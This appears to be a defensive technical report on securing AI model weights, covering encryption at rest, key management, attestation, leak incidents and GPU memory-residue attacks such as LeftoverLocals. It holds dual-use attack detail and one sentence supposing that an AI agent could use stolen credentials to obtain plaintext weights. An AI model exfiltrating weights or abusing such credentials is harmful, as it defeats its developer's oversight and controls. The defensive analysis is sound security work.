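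The loading program knows which chunk it expects at each position, so it can detect several kinds of tampering:

- If someone swaps chunks 7 and 8, the program decrypts each with the wrong nonce and neither tag matches.
- If someone removes chunk 7, chunk 8 moves into its place and fails the same check.
- If someone cuts off the end of the file, the remaining chunks still give the total as 14,902, so the program knows that some are missing.
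- If someone inserts a chunk from another file, its tag doesn't match because that file has a different key.

These checks don't catch an attacker who replaces the entire file, including its encrypted key, with an older version, because all the tags in the older version are valid. To detect the switch, the developer needs a record of which version is current, stored where the attacker can't change it.

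*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that extends Safetensors, a popular format for weights, and encrypts each tensor (a table of weights) with its own key. A signed header at the start of the file holds the nonces, tags and encrypted keys. These add about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB in total for a model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors.

The header stays unencrypted so that existing software can find each tensor and load only those it needs. However, the header lists the name and shape of every tensor, so a thief without the keys can't run the model but can learn much of its architecture. A developer who considers the architecture secret would have to encrypt the header too and give up compatibility with existing tools.

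Zhu and colleagues also let developers encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of an 8-billion-parameter model's tensors increased saving time by about 5%. They suggest encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, but this test measured speed, not what an attacker could do with the unencrypted 90%. If the model was fine-tuned from a published one, an attacker could replace the encrypted tensors with the published ones and might get a working model. Partial encryption makes more sense for an adapter, because all the private training is in separate tensors.

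### Reading a corpus, loading weights and saving checkpoints

The best chunk size depends on how the developer uses the file. During training, many workers read different parts of the corpus in random order. A worker that reads a 4 KiB document from a 64 MiB chunk has to decrypt 16,384 times as much data as it uses. Chunks of 64 KiB reduce this to 16 times, and their tags would add only about 2.4 GB to a 10 TB corpus. XTS can decrypt individual sectors, which suits random reading, but it doesn't detect tampering, and corpora particularly need that protection. A developer who relies on XTS should therefore also keep a cryptographic hash of each part of the corpus.

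A server usually loads a weight file in full, so encrypting it in large chunks causes no waste. Different cores can decrypt different chunks at the same time. But many servers load the same file, and each needs access to the data key, which gives an attacker more places to look for it.

Training programs write checkpoints in bursts, and the accelerators may have to wait for each write to finish. If 1,000 servers share a 14 TB checkpoint, each has to encrypt 14 GB. Zhu and colleagues encrypted a tensor of about 300 MiB in 0.0458 seconds, or 6.8 GB per second. At that rate, each server would need about two seconds. If the servers share a key, the developer can prevent two of them from using the same nonce by giving each server its own number for the nonce's first four bytes. The developer then has to manage those numbers as carefully as the counters.

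### What encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues decrypted the tensor in 0.055 seconds, a rate of about 5.6 GB per second. If one core works at that speed, decrypting the 1 TB file takes just under three minutes. On 64 cores it would take 2.8 seconds in theory, and somewhat longer in practice because the cores share main memory. Reading the file may take much longer than decrypting it. At 130 MB per second, the faster of the uncached speeds in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reading would take more than two hours.

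The complete CryptoTensors software is far slower than its cipher alone. Zhu and colleagues tested it on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using the software libraries PyTorch and NumPy. Saving an encrypted model took about 62% longer on average, and loading one took 125% longer with NumPy and 5,809% longer with PyTorch.

| Loading the 32-billion-parameter model | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
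|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 41.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| PyTorch | 1.6 seconds | 95.3 seconds |

The encrypted model took almost the same time with both libraries, so the percentage for PyTorch is so high mainly because the unencrypted version was so fast. The researchers' hard disk is far too slow to read about 65 GB in 1.6 seconds, so the file was probably already in the page cache. If a server had to read the model from a slow disk, both versions would take much longer and the relative difference would be smaller.

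Most of the extra time went to copying and converting data rather than to AES decryption. Loading the 300 MiB tensor in PyTorch took 0.41 seconds, of which 45% was spent copying the encrypted data, 13.5% decrypting it, and 41% converting the decrypted data into a form that Python programs can use. At the overall speed of the 32-billion-parameter test, a 1 TB model would take about 24 minutes to load, compared with three minutes for the decryption alone. Better software could avoid much of this delay and reduce memory use, which peaked at about three times the normal level when loading in PyTorch.

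The software decrypts each tensor once and keeps the plaintext in memory, so decryption adds overhead at startup but not to each answer. This overhead matters most to a service that often starts new servers to handle bursts of demand.

Confidential computing protects the weights after loading, but it also slows loading. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters took significantly longer to load with confidential computing on, while unloading took at most 0.01 seconds with or without it. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) tested a protected environment for models on users' own devices. Preparing a model took 16% to 41% longer in that environment, and the whole process of producing an answer took 17% to 22% longer.

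### Signing weights

A digital signature shows that a file is unaltered but doesn't hide its contents. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the weights and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a valid one for a different file. Openly published weights therefore need a signature but no encryption.

A GCM tag also detects changes, but only those made by someone without the data key. Anyone who can decrypt a chunk can alter it and compute a new valid tag. If 500 servers hold the key to a weight file, an intruder on any of them could produce a modified model that the other 499 would accept. A signature prevents this as long as the private signing key isn't on any of those servers.

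In CryptoTensors, the developer signs the header, which includes the GCM tags. But someone with the data key can construct a different tensor with the same tag, because GCM doesn't use a cryptographic hash to compute its tags. If the developer signed a list of cryptographic hashes, one for each chunk, the loading program could detect the substitution by checking each chunk as it arrived. For the 1 TB file, a list of 32-byte hashes would take up 477 KB.

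The program also has to load the same data it checked. If it verifies a file and then opens it again by name, an attacker may be able to replace the file in between. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) compared loading by file path with loading from the verified bytes, in a service that runs adapters under confidential computing. The median loading time was 6.17 seconds from verified bytes and 5.62 seconds by path. Startup took an estimated 8% longer with verified bytes, but the 95% interval ran from 10% faster to 30% slower, so the test doesn't establish that the safer method is slower.

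A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe. If someone corrupted the training data before the developer trained and signed the model, the signature would still be valid. A signature also stays valid on an old version with a known fault, so users need to check the version too.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would threaten some methods of exchanging keys much more than it would threaten AES-256. Grover's algorithm, the best known general quantum attack on a cipher, would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to search the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, which is far too many. Shor's algorithm, however, could efficiently break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which many systems use to agree on keys or send them. An attacker could copy an encrypted weight file today, along with its RSA-protected data key, and decrypt both once such a computer exists. For data that must stay secret for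 decades, such as patient notes, the developer should therefore replace the vulnerable key exchanges well before anyone can build the computer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends version 1.2 or later of TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, for sending weights, but the quantum-resistant key exchanges now coming into use require version 1.3.

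## Who can decrypt: keys, authorised access and real exposures

Encryption protects a file from a thief who has only the drive. An engineer or server with the right permissions can still have the file decrypted, usually without handling a key, and so can anyone who steals their credentials. Who can read the file depends on where the developer keeps the keys, who may use them, and what those users get back.

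### Envelope encryption

The usual combination of a data key for the file and a wrapping key for the data key is called envelope encryption. If the developer of the hospital model stores its weights in a bucket, a cloud container for files, the process runs like this:

1. The developer's server asks a key service for a new data key. The service generates 32 random bytes and returns them in two forms, one readable and one wrapped.
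2. The server encrypts the weights with the readable data key.
3. It erases the readable key from its memory and stores the wrapped one beside the encrypted file.
4. When another server needs the model, it downloads both and sends the wrapped key to the key service, along with its own credentials.
5. The key service checks whether that server has permission. If it does, the service unwraps the data key, returns it over an encrypted connection and records the request in a log.
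6. The second server decrypts the weights and loads them.

The wrapped key can safely be stored next to the file because it is useless without the wrapping key, which never leaves the key service. The key service never receives the weights. To read them, someone needs both a copy of the file and permission to unwrap its key, and the developer can put different people in charge of each.

The two layers also make the wrapping key quick to replace. For 10,000 files with a data key each, the service only has to rewrap 320 KB of keys, and the files stay as they are. Replacing the wrapping key does not stop an intruder who already has a data key, however. To shut that person out, the developer has to re-encrypt the file with a new data key, and any copy the intruder made earlier will still open with the old one.

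The log is useful, but it records requests to unwrap data keys, not every use of those keys. A server can unwrap a data key once, keep it in memory and decrypt the file every day for six months, and the log will show a single request. It also won't show what the server did with the plaintext.

A developer can make permissions more precise by attaching a label to each wrapped key, such as the name of the file the key encrypts. The key service then unwraps the key only if the request includes the same label. An intruder whose stolen credentials cover only the label "public datasets" can't use them to unwrap the key to the weights.

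### Hardware that guards the wrapping key

An intruder who copied the wrapping key could unwrap every data key wrapped with it, without using the service or appearing in its log. Organisations therefore keep wrapping keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that generates keys, uses them internally and doesn't output them in readable form. Many HSMs also erase their keys if someone tries to open the casing. A cloud key service is essentially a group of HSMs behind software that checks permissions and keeps the log.

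The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that the EU Code calls for does a similar job for a single computer. It is either a small, cheap chip on the circuit board or a protected part of the processor. A TPM can also tie a key to the computer's software. While the computer starts, each program computes a hash of the next program and sends that hash to the TPM before running the program. The TPM unwraps the key only if the hashes match the ones recorded when the owner set it up. If a thief starts the computer with a different operating system, the hashes differ and the TPM does not unwrap the key.

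A TPM is far too slow to encrypt a weight file. At 100 KB per second, a 2 TB file would take about 230 days. The TPM can instead unwrap a 32-byte data key in a second or less, and the main processor can then use that key to decrypt the file at several gigabytes per second. HSMs are faster than TPMs, but sending terabytes through them would still cause a queue and put the plaintext inside one more device.

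Each TPM belongs to one machine, so a developer running a model on 500 servers has to wrap the data key 500 times, once for each TPM, and once more for every server it adds. With a central key service, the developer needs only one wrapped copy, but every server needs credentials for the service, which an intruder can steal.

Both kinds of hardware prevent an intruder from copying the wrapping key, but an intruder who controls an authorised server can still use it, because the request looks the same as a legitimate one.

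RAND's security levels require stricter protection of keys as the expected attacker gets stronger. At SL1, Nevo and colleagues ask only for a best effort at 128-bit encryption. SL2 requires 256 bits, a key management system, and a password or authentication device for using the decryption keys. At SL3, the machines that hold weights or their keys may not also run less secure applications or serve other organisations, which rules out an ordinary shared cloud server. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while some were well behind. This is one person's impression, since laboratories don't publish their levels. If it was right, many laboratories had good key management but weren't yet reliably protected against their own staff, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders.

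### What the cloud operator can still do

A customer who rents storage can let the provider manage the wrapping key, manage it themselves in the provider's key service, or keep it elsewhere.

| Wrapping key | What the customer controls | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held | Who may read each file | Decrypt any stored file |
| Customer-managed, in the provider's key service | Also who may use the key, and whether it is enabled | Decrypt stored files if it bypasses its own permission checks while the key exists |
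| Externally held, in the customer's own HSM or with another company | Also whether to answer each request to unwrap | Decrypt only files whose data keys it has already received |

Customer-managed keys give the customer less independence from the operator than the name implies, because the operator's software enforces the customer's rules on the operator's HSMs. The keys mainly protect against other readers. They give the customer a second set of permissions, a log of every request to use the key and a way to block all access at once by disabling it.

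A customer that relies on its provider's permission checks is trusting the provider to keep intruders out as well as to act honestly. Nevo and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which Chinese spies obtained a Microsoft signing key that they could use to forge credentials for customers' email.

With an external key, the operator has to ask the customer each time it needs a data key unwrapped. If a court orders the operator to hand over a stored file, it can provide only ciphertext, unless it kept the data key from an earlier request. External keys also make access less reliable. If the customer's HSM or the connection to it fails, new servers can't load the model, and if the only copy of the wrapping key is destroyed, access to the files is lost. For SL5, Nevo and colleagues accept that risk and recommend having no backup way to retrieve a key, because an attacker could use it too.

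In all three arrangements, the weights become readable on the operator's machine when a rented server loads the model. An external key lets the customer refuse a request, but does not show whether the server making the request is safe.

### Releasing a key only to an attested machine

A key service can require an attestation before it releases a key. The attestation shows what hardware the requesting machine is and what software it runs, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get the key. A May 2026 guide from the software company Red Hat explains how this works for a server with an NVIDIA GPU. The owner of the secret has to trust a different party at almost every step.

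1. The machine measures itself. The processor runs the customer's software in a protected environment, whose memory the operator can read only in encrypted form, and records hashes of what it loads there. The GPU checks that its own firmware is genuine. The owner has to trust the chip makers, Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU.
2. The machine contacts the key service and receives a challenge. Its report has to respond to that challenge, so an intruder can't send an old report from a healthy machine.
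3. The machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the key service. The owner doesn't have to trust the network in between, because any change would invalidate the signatures.
4. A verifier checks the reports. Red Hat's software checks the processor's report itself and passes the GPU's to an online service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA therefore makes the GPU and also judges whether it is in a trustworthy state.
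5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which describe the hardware and software that the owner accepts. The owner has to trust whoever compiled them.
6. If the results satisfy the owner's policy, the key service releases the key. The owner has to trust the key service to apply the policy, so it makes little sense to let the cloud operator run it if the aim is to keep the operator out.

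The attestation report can include a public key whose private half exists only inside the protected environment. The key service encrypts the data key with that public key before sending it, so only the attested machine can decrypt it, even if the operator or someone else intercepts the reply.

An attestation shows that a machine runs what its owner approved, but the owner may have approved something unsafe. For example, Red Hat's demonstration guide turns on a setting that lets readers inspect the attestation result. The guide warns against using this setting in production because it can leave the workload open to attack, but includes it in the reference values, so the demonstration machine passes attestation.

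The result of the check can also sound more complete than it is. The verifier rates a machine on eight aspects, and values from 2 to 31 count as approval. In the demonstration, the processor and the GPU both received the overall result "affirming". Both had approving values for hardware, configuration and executable files, but the other five aspects, including the file system and stored data, were rated zero, which means that the verifier made no finding. A developer should read the individual values before trusting the summary.

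The key service cannot take back a key once it has released it. NVIDIA (2025) describes some protection in the GPU's driver. A "ready-state" flag tracks whether the machine has passed attestation. If the driver shuts down, it destroys the keys it shares with the GPU, which then needs a full reset before it can agree on new ones. These measures protect the connection to the GPU, but they don't retrieve a data key that a faulty program has already sent elsewhere.

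Red Hat's software also limits model size, because it can give each container (an isolated package of software) only one GPU in confidential mode. One GPU is enough for the hospital's model with 8 billion parameters, but a model with 2 TB of weights has to be spread over many. NVIDIA also has a mode in which several protected GPUs can exchange data, but it has its own restrictions.

For SL4, Nevo and colleagues propose a stricter design. The protected environment generates the key to the weights, stores the only copy of it, and runs only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response. This leaves no outside key service to attack or trick. But each protected machine needs its own encrypted copy of the weights, which becomes unreadable if the machine breaks. This would be hard to operate for a company that adds hundreds of servers during a busy hour, but a laboratory with a few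 permanent machines might accept it.

### Why encryption at rest may do little against the theft of weights

A sceptic would say that most of this effort protects the weights at the wrong moment, because a model has to be decrypted before it can run. A company that serves the public decrypts its model on every server that answers users, including each new one it starts. All those servers have permission to unwrap the data key. So do the programs that install software on them and, at many companies, the engineers who repair them. An intruder who takes over one of these servers, programs or engineers' accounts can get the plaintext weights without breaking AES or an HSM. This is also true if the intruder is an AI agent, because a key service checks the credential, not who or what presents it.

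The risk grows with the number of authorised machines. If each of 500 servers had an independent 0.1% chance per year of falling to an intruder, the chance that at least one would fall is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With five servers, it would be 0.5%. Real servers aren't independent, since they usually run the same software, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

Credentials are also easier to steal than keys in an HSM. Nevo and colleagues cite a scan of PyPI, the main public library of Python software, that found 57 working access keys to Amazon's cloud in packages anyone could download. They also cite the breach of the password-manager company LastPass. The attacker got in through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer and took the corporate vault of secrets. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. An AI laboratory could lose its secrets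 in the same way.

### What it does prevent

Physical theft is the easiest threat to counter with encryption. Examples listed by Nevo and colleagues include the 2006 theft of a laptop holding data on US veterans and a 2007 raid by masked thieves on a Chicago data centre that had been raided before. If the drives had been encrypted and locked, the thieves would have got the hardware but not the data.

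Encryption's less obvious benefits matter more for weights. Copies of a model end up in backups, on local drives and in remote storage, and without encryption anyone who could reach one could read it. With encryption, perhaps 3,000 people at a large company and its cloud provider can still reach some copy, but only the 40 people and programs that can unwrap the key can read it. Encryption also makes a forgotten copy much less dangerous, as long as nobody stored the key with it. The developer can later make all the encrypted copies unreadable by destroying the key.

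Encryption also forces an intruder to make a request that the developer can see. Copying an unencrypted backup may look like routine maintenance, but a request to unwrap the key to the company's best model should set off an alarm if it comes from an account that has never made one. The alarm helps only if somebody is watching and can react within the few hours it may take to copy the file.

Encryption doesn't stop intruders who already have the credentials of an authorised machine, and for unreleased weights those are the intruders that matter most. This is a better reason to reduce the number of people and programs that can decrypt than to leave the files unencrypted. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for encrypting stored data and controlling access to it in the same item, and adds multifactor login so that a stolen password alone doesn't open the cloud account.

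At SL3, Nevo and colleagues want even authorised users to work with the weights without being able to read them. A researcher could send text to the model and receive an answer. For fine-tuning, the researcher would send inputs and error signals through an interface, and the protected system would do the rest. Only people with a concrete need would get more than that:

- at most 100 people could run their own code on the weights, with a strict cap on how much data they can take out
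- at most 50 could use the weights freely on a computer with no network connection
- at most 20 could copy them, with approval from several people each time.

Such interfaces are hard to design, because even a function that returns a single weight lets a program copy the whole model by calling it once for each weight. The interfaces are also inconvenient, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights.

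The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The dispute matters less when researchers use interfaces that only let them query the model, since they then add little risk of a full copy.

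### Microsoft's storage link

In 2023, the security company Wiz found that Microsoft had exposed 38 TB of private files for almost three years. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a research team had posted a link on the code-sharing site GitHub for downloading image-recognition models from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The link gave access to the entire storage account instead of only the models. The account also held backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

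Azure encrypts stored files automatically, but this made no difference because the link contained a SAS token, a signed piece of text that specifies what its holder may do. When someone presented the token, Azure decrypted the requested file and sent it, as designed. A customer-managed key would probably not have helped either, because Azure's storage service unwraps the data key with the account's own permission and doesn't require the visitor to have permission to use the key.

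The token was also hard for Microsoft to notice. An employee can create such a token on their own computer by signing it with the account's master key, so Azure has no record that it exists. The storage account looked private in every setting. This token first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 and expired in October 2021, but the next day somebody extended it to 2051. To cancel such a token, the owner has to replace the account's master key, which also cancels every other token signed with the old key.

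Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2023) quotes the company as saying that no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk. Some employees' messages were readable, which this statement doesn't cover.

If the backups had been encrypted client-side, visitors would have downloaded only ciphertext. But the key would have had to be stored elsewhere, and the backups were full of keys and passwords. Wiz recommends the simpler remedy of keeping public files in a separate storage account, so that a link with too many permissions exposes nothing private. For temporary sharing, Azure also has a token that lasts at most seven days and is tied to its creator's identity.

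The token also allowed visitors to change and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the published models with altered ones containing hidden code, which their file format can run when someone opens the file. Encryption at rest can't prevent that, since Azure would have encrypted the altered files just like the originals. If Microsoft had signed the models, users who checked the signatures would have noticed the change.

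### Ransomware that used the cloud's own encryption

In January 2025, the security vendor Halcyon reported that attackers had used the encryption in Amazon's S3 storage service to lock customers out of their own data. S3 lets a customer supply its own encryption key with each request. Amazon uses the key to encrypt or decrypt the file and doesn't keep it. The feature suits customers who don't want Amazon to hold their keys.

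According to Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), the attackers used account credentials they already had from the victims, some of which people had accidentally made public, and exploited no flaw in Amazon's systems. They had AWS re-encrypt the victims' files with a key that only the attackers held, and set the files to be deleted within seven days to pressure the victims to pay. Amazon's log recorded a fingerprint of the key, but nobody can reconstruct the key from it.

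Halcyon's report is weak evidence of a trend, because the firm knew of two victims, didn't identify them as AI companies, and sells protection against ransomware. The method would work just as well on a training corpus or checkpoints. A developer that lost every checkpoint of an unfinished run would have to start again, even if the attackers had read nothing.

Encryption at rest with provider-held keys would not have helped, because the service decrypts a file for any valid credential. A customer-managed key might have helped if the stolen credentials gave access to the storage but not to the key. The attackers could not then have read the files to re-encrypt them, though they might still have deleted them.

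CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), an alert from the country's cybersecurity agency, notes that victims could restore their data if they had switched on versioning, which keeps the old copy of a file when a new one replaces it. Halcyon's statement that there was no known way to recover the data without paying was therefore too pessimistic for some customers. Versioning works only if the stolen credentials can't also delete the old copies. Backups that nobody can alter for a fixed period are safer, and RAND recommends them for AI systems that companies run on their own premises.

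Customers can also block the feature for accounts that don't need it, as Halcyon advises. Amazon responded by recommending credentials that expire quickly, so that any left in published code soon stop working.

### The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

The best-known leaks of model weights didn't involve a break-in. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

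Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for access. Within weeks, anyone could download a copy from the internet. Encryption at rest on Meta's storage could not protect the copies researchers had downloaded, because they needed readable files to run the model on their own machines. Any of these researchers, or anyone who broke into their computers, could pass the files on.

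The Mistral model appeared online under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The leaked file was a quantized version of an older model. It carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show where a copy came from but can't be used to recover it.

In both cases the leaked copy was outside the developer's control before it leaked. A developer can avoid this by keeping the weights file and letting outsiders use the model over the internet, which is how most leading laboratories serve the public. That doesn't suit a customer who must run the model on its own premises, such as a hospital that may not send patient notes elsewhere. The developer could instead deliver the weights encrypted and release the data key only to attested hardware in the customer's building. The customer's employees could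 then use the model but couldn't copy it in readable form unless they defeated the hardware's protections.

Mistral could hardly have relied on this at the time. In mid-2024, months after the leak, Nevo and colleagues judged that confidential computing on GPUs was not ready for production, although the experts they consulted overwhelmingly saw it as the next step for protecting weights. Products that Red Hat and NVIDIA now document make it possible for a small model. But the customer still has physical possession of the machine, and current GPU protections don't cover an attacker who can open the case.

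## What has been recovered from reused accelerator memory

When a server loads a model, it puts readable weights in the accelerator's memory, and they can stay there after the program that used them has ended. If nobody clears the memory before the accelerator passes to another user, that user may be able to read the weights. Researchers have tested real hardware for such leaks since at least 2013. From other users' programs, they have recovered pictures, fragments of documents and a chatbot's answers, but apparently never a complete weight file.

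### What counts as residue

Data in memory is residue if an earlier program wrote it, that program has since released the memory, and a later program can still read the original values with ordinary instructions. The two programs may belong to different tenants, to two employees who share a server, or to the same person. Clearing memory between users removes residue, but it doesn't solve three related problems:

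- A side-channel attacker never reads the data. The attacker infers it from how the computer behaves while processing it, for example from how long an operation takes. GPUs compress image data, and the result depends on the image. *GPU.zip* describes how a malicious web page could use this to work out pixels from another page.
- Rowhammer changes data instead of revealing it. Accessing one row of memory cells very often can disturb the neighbouring cells and flip their bits. *ShadowScope* (2025), a paper on monitoring GPUs, cites a study from the same year that found such attacks practical on GPU memory. They could damage a model's weights without the attacker ever seeing them.
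- In cold-boot recovery, someone with physical access cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their charge has drained away. The next tenant of a rented accelerator has only a login.

Researchers don't always use these terms consistently. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) call their method a side channel, but it reads values that an earlier program left in a GPU's registers. Those values are residue by this definition.

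*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) describes a leak that could be mistaken for leftover data. A program can ask for more registers than a GPU has, and the GPU then keeps the excess in its off-chip memory. On one generation of NVIDIA cards, this gave a program access to memory that another program was still using. It exposed only 64 KB in two rounds, when the other program had reserved 32 MB. The fault was in how the GPU separated the two programs. Clearing memory on release would not have prevented the leak, because the other program hadn't released anything.

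### Why data stays behind

When a program releases memory, the system usually just marks it as free and leaves the old values in place. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, explain that this also happens in ordinary main memory, but the operating system ensures that a new program sees only zeros where it has not yet written. A graphics card manages its own memory outside the operating system's control, and the cards of that time gave no such guarantee.

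GPU makers had put speed ahead of clearing memory, because their chips mostly drew graphics and a leak between programs on somebody's own computer seemed to matter little. Clearing takes time in proportion to the amount of memory. The small memories on the chip would also need clearing constantly, because a GPU runs a long series of short programs called kernels, each of which may do a single matrix multiplication, and the same on-chip memory passes from one kernel to the next.

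Poor documentation made the problem worse. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that vendors did not document what happened to released memory, and that the division of work between hardware and software changed from one GPU generation to the next. An application programmer could therefore assume that the driver (the software that controls the card) cleared the memory when the driver actually left that to the application.

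### Early tests with virtual machines

A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the provider's hardware. The provider can connect a GPU directly to one virtual machine, and later to another. Maurice, Neumann and colleagues (2014), in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, tested whether data survives that change. One program wrote recognisable text into an NVIDIA card's off-chip memory and ended. The researchers then changed the user, restarted the machine, reset the card or replaced the virtual machine, and a second program searched the memory for the text.

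The results depended on error-correcting code (ECC), an option that stores extra check bits so that the card can repair memory errors:

| Between writing and searching | ECC on | ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| Another user logged in | Text found | Text found |
| The virtual machine restarted | Not found | Text found |
| The card was reset | Not found | Text found |
| A new virtual machine replaced the old one | Not found | Text found |
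| The physical machine lost power | Not found | Not found |

With ECC off, a new virtual machine could read what a deleted one had left behind. This happened with both hypervisors the researchers tried, Xen and KVM.

ECC prevented the leak only as a side effect. When the driver loaded with ECC on, it overwrote the memory, apparently just to initialize the check bits. If the driver stayed loaded while one user replaced another, the memory was not overwritten and the text stayed there. ECC also takes up 12.5% of the memory, so customers had a reason to switch it off, and those who did would have lost this protection without warning.

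Maurice and colleagues found the same behaviour within a single rented machine in Amazon's cloud. They could not test whether data passed between customers, because that would have meant renting many machines in the hope of getting one that a particular customer had just given up. Amazon's default settings were the ones that cleared the memory, and its security team replied that it was already dealing with the problem in the steps before a machine goes to a new customer. The researchers could not check how Amazon cleared the cards.

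They also tested whether a user could clear old data with a program that reserves as much GPU memory as it can and overwrites it. A full snapshot of the card still contained part of the old data because the memory manager had not given the program all of the memory. A customer who runs such a program before leaving therefore can't be sure that it erased everything.

Other early studies recovered data left behind by real programs. Maurice and colleagues report that *CUDA Leaks* recovered both the secret key and the unencrypted data from programs that ran AES on a GPU. *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2014) found that widely used NVIDIA and AMD cards did not clear memory before giving it to a new program. The browsers' leftover images were in a scrambled order that the researchers couldn't undo, but they could often tell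 which page somebody had visited by comparing the remains with samples from known pages.

Zhou and colleagues recovered the pictures themselves from two AMD cards and an NVIDIA card with between 512 MB and 1 GB of memory. Google Chrome, Adobe Reader, the image editor GIMP and the mathematics program Matlab all left readable data behind, including parts of web addresses and lines of text from documents.

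To measure how reliably they could recover data, the researchers wrote a program that loaded 29 photographs into an AMD card's memory and ended without clearing it. They recovered all 29. The search also found pictures that the program had never loaded, probably from other software on the machine. When they repeated the test with one virtual machine replacing another, they recovered 25 photographs completely and two partly, and lost two. The switch took longer, which gave other software more time to overwrite the leftover data.

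All the cards in these experiments are now more than a decade old, so the results are weak evidence about current clouds. But the results do show that off-chip memory can carry a large amount of data from one virtual machine to the next.

Photographs are also easier to recognise than weights. Neighbouring rows of a picture resemble each other, and Zhou and colleagues used this to work out where each picture started and how wide it was. The rows of a table of weights don't resemble each other in this way, so its edges would be harder to find in a memory dump.

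### LeftoverLocals

The best-known experiment with a language model is *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits. The company gave the same name to the flaw it had found. On some GPUs, a kernel could read what the previous kernel had left in local memory, a part of the on-chip memory, even if the two kernels belonged to different users.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors. One program filled the GPU's local memory with a known value, and a second program looked for it. The second program found the value on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later told Trail of Bits that some GPUs designed by Imagination had the same flaw.

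For the demonstration with a language model, they used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card. It has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total, and the listener could read all of it after a kernel ended. The model had 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers, each with a large matrix multiplication, so the total for one query was

33 × 5.5 MB ≈ 181 MB.

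About half of that was inputs to the layers. The rest, around 80 MB, came from the weights. The model was about 4.4 GB when quantized to roughly five bits per weight, so 80 MB is less than 2% of it.

The attacker could recover the answer without stealing the rest of the weights, because the victim was using a model that anyone can download, and 80 MB of leftover data was enough to identify it. At the end of each step, a language model multiplies a large table of weights by a short list of numbers, and the result determines the next token. The table took up about 128 MB, far too much for local memory, but the list took up about 4 KB and stayed there in full. The researchers could therefore take the list from the leftover data and the table from the public copy of the model, repeat the calculation, and read the answer one token at a time.

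The copied text was close to the original, but the listener sometimes missed a token or read the same one twice. It also replaced some words, usually with similar ones, such as "Facebook" for another company's name.

Several conditions limit what this experiment proves about other systems:

- The listener has to run on the same GPU while the victim is using it. Arriving an hour later isn't enough, because other kernels will have overwritten the local memory.
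- The researchers replaced one of the serving program's routines, a matrix calculation, with a version of their own that used local memory in a more typical way. They believed that an attack on the original routine was possible but more complicated.
- The attacker needs the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, the paper version of the report, state this as a requirement for identifying the model and repeating its final step.

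The last condition makes users of published models easier targets than users of secret ones. Fine-tuning a published model may not make it much safer. If the hospital from the earlier example fine-tunes with an adapter that does not change the final table, an attacker could still use the public copy of that table.

Victims would be unlikely to notice, since GPUs didn't check for or log reads of memory that a program had never written to. Victims also couldn't easily protect themselves. An application can clear local memory at the end of every kernel, but most kernels come from libraries that its programmers didn't write and may not be able to inspect.

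### Whether clouds were exposed

Trail of Bits doubted that the largest clouds were vulnerable, because it thought providers such as Amazon and Microsoft probably either did not let different customers share a GPU at the same time or used technology that physically divides the chip between them. It had no conclusive evidence, since providers publish little about their systems. The researchers did see the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between containers, which many companies use to keep their own teams' programs apart.

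Other evidence makes this doubt a little less reassuring. Pustelnik and colleagues note that Google's service for running containers lets up to 48 tenants share one GPU. Simultaneous sharing therefore did exist in a major cloud, though this doesn't show that the service leaked data, since many of its GPUs come from NVIDIA and were not affected by this flaw. AMD's security bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, lists a separate fix for leaks between virtual machines on two data-centre accelerators, the MI210 and the MI300X.

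### What the vendors did

For every vendor except AMD, the latest reported state is from early 2024.

| Vendor | Affected? | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes, including data-centre accelerators | Optional protective mode, available since May 2024 and off by default (July 2025) |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in the A17 and M3 chips; an older iPad appeared fixed, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip did not |
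| Qualcomm | Yes | New firmware fixed some devices; others may have remained exposed |
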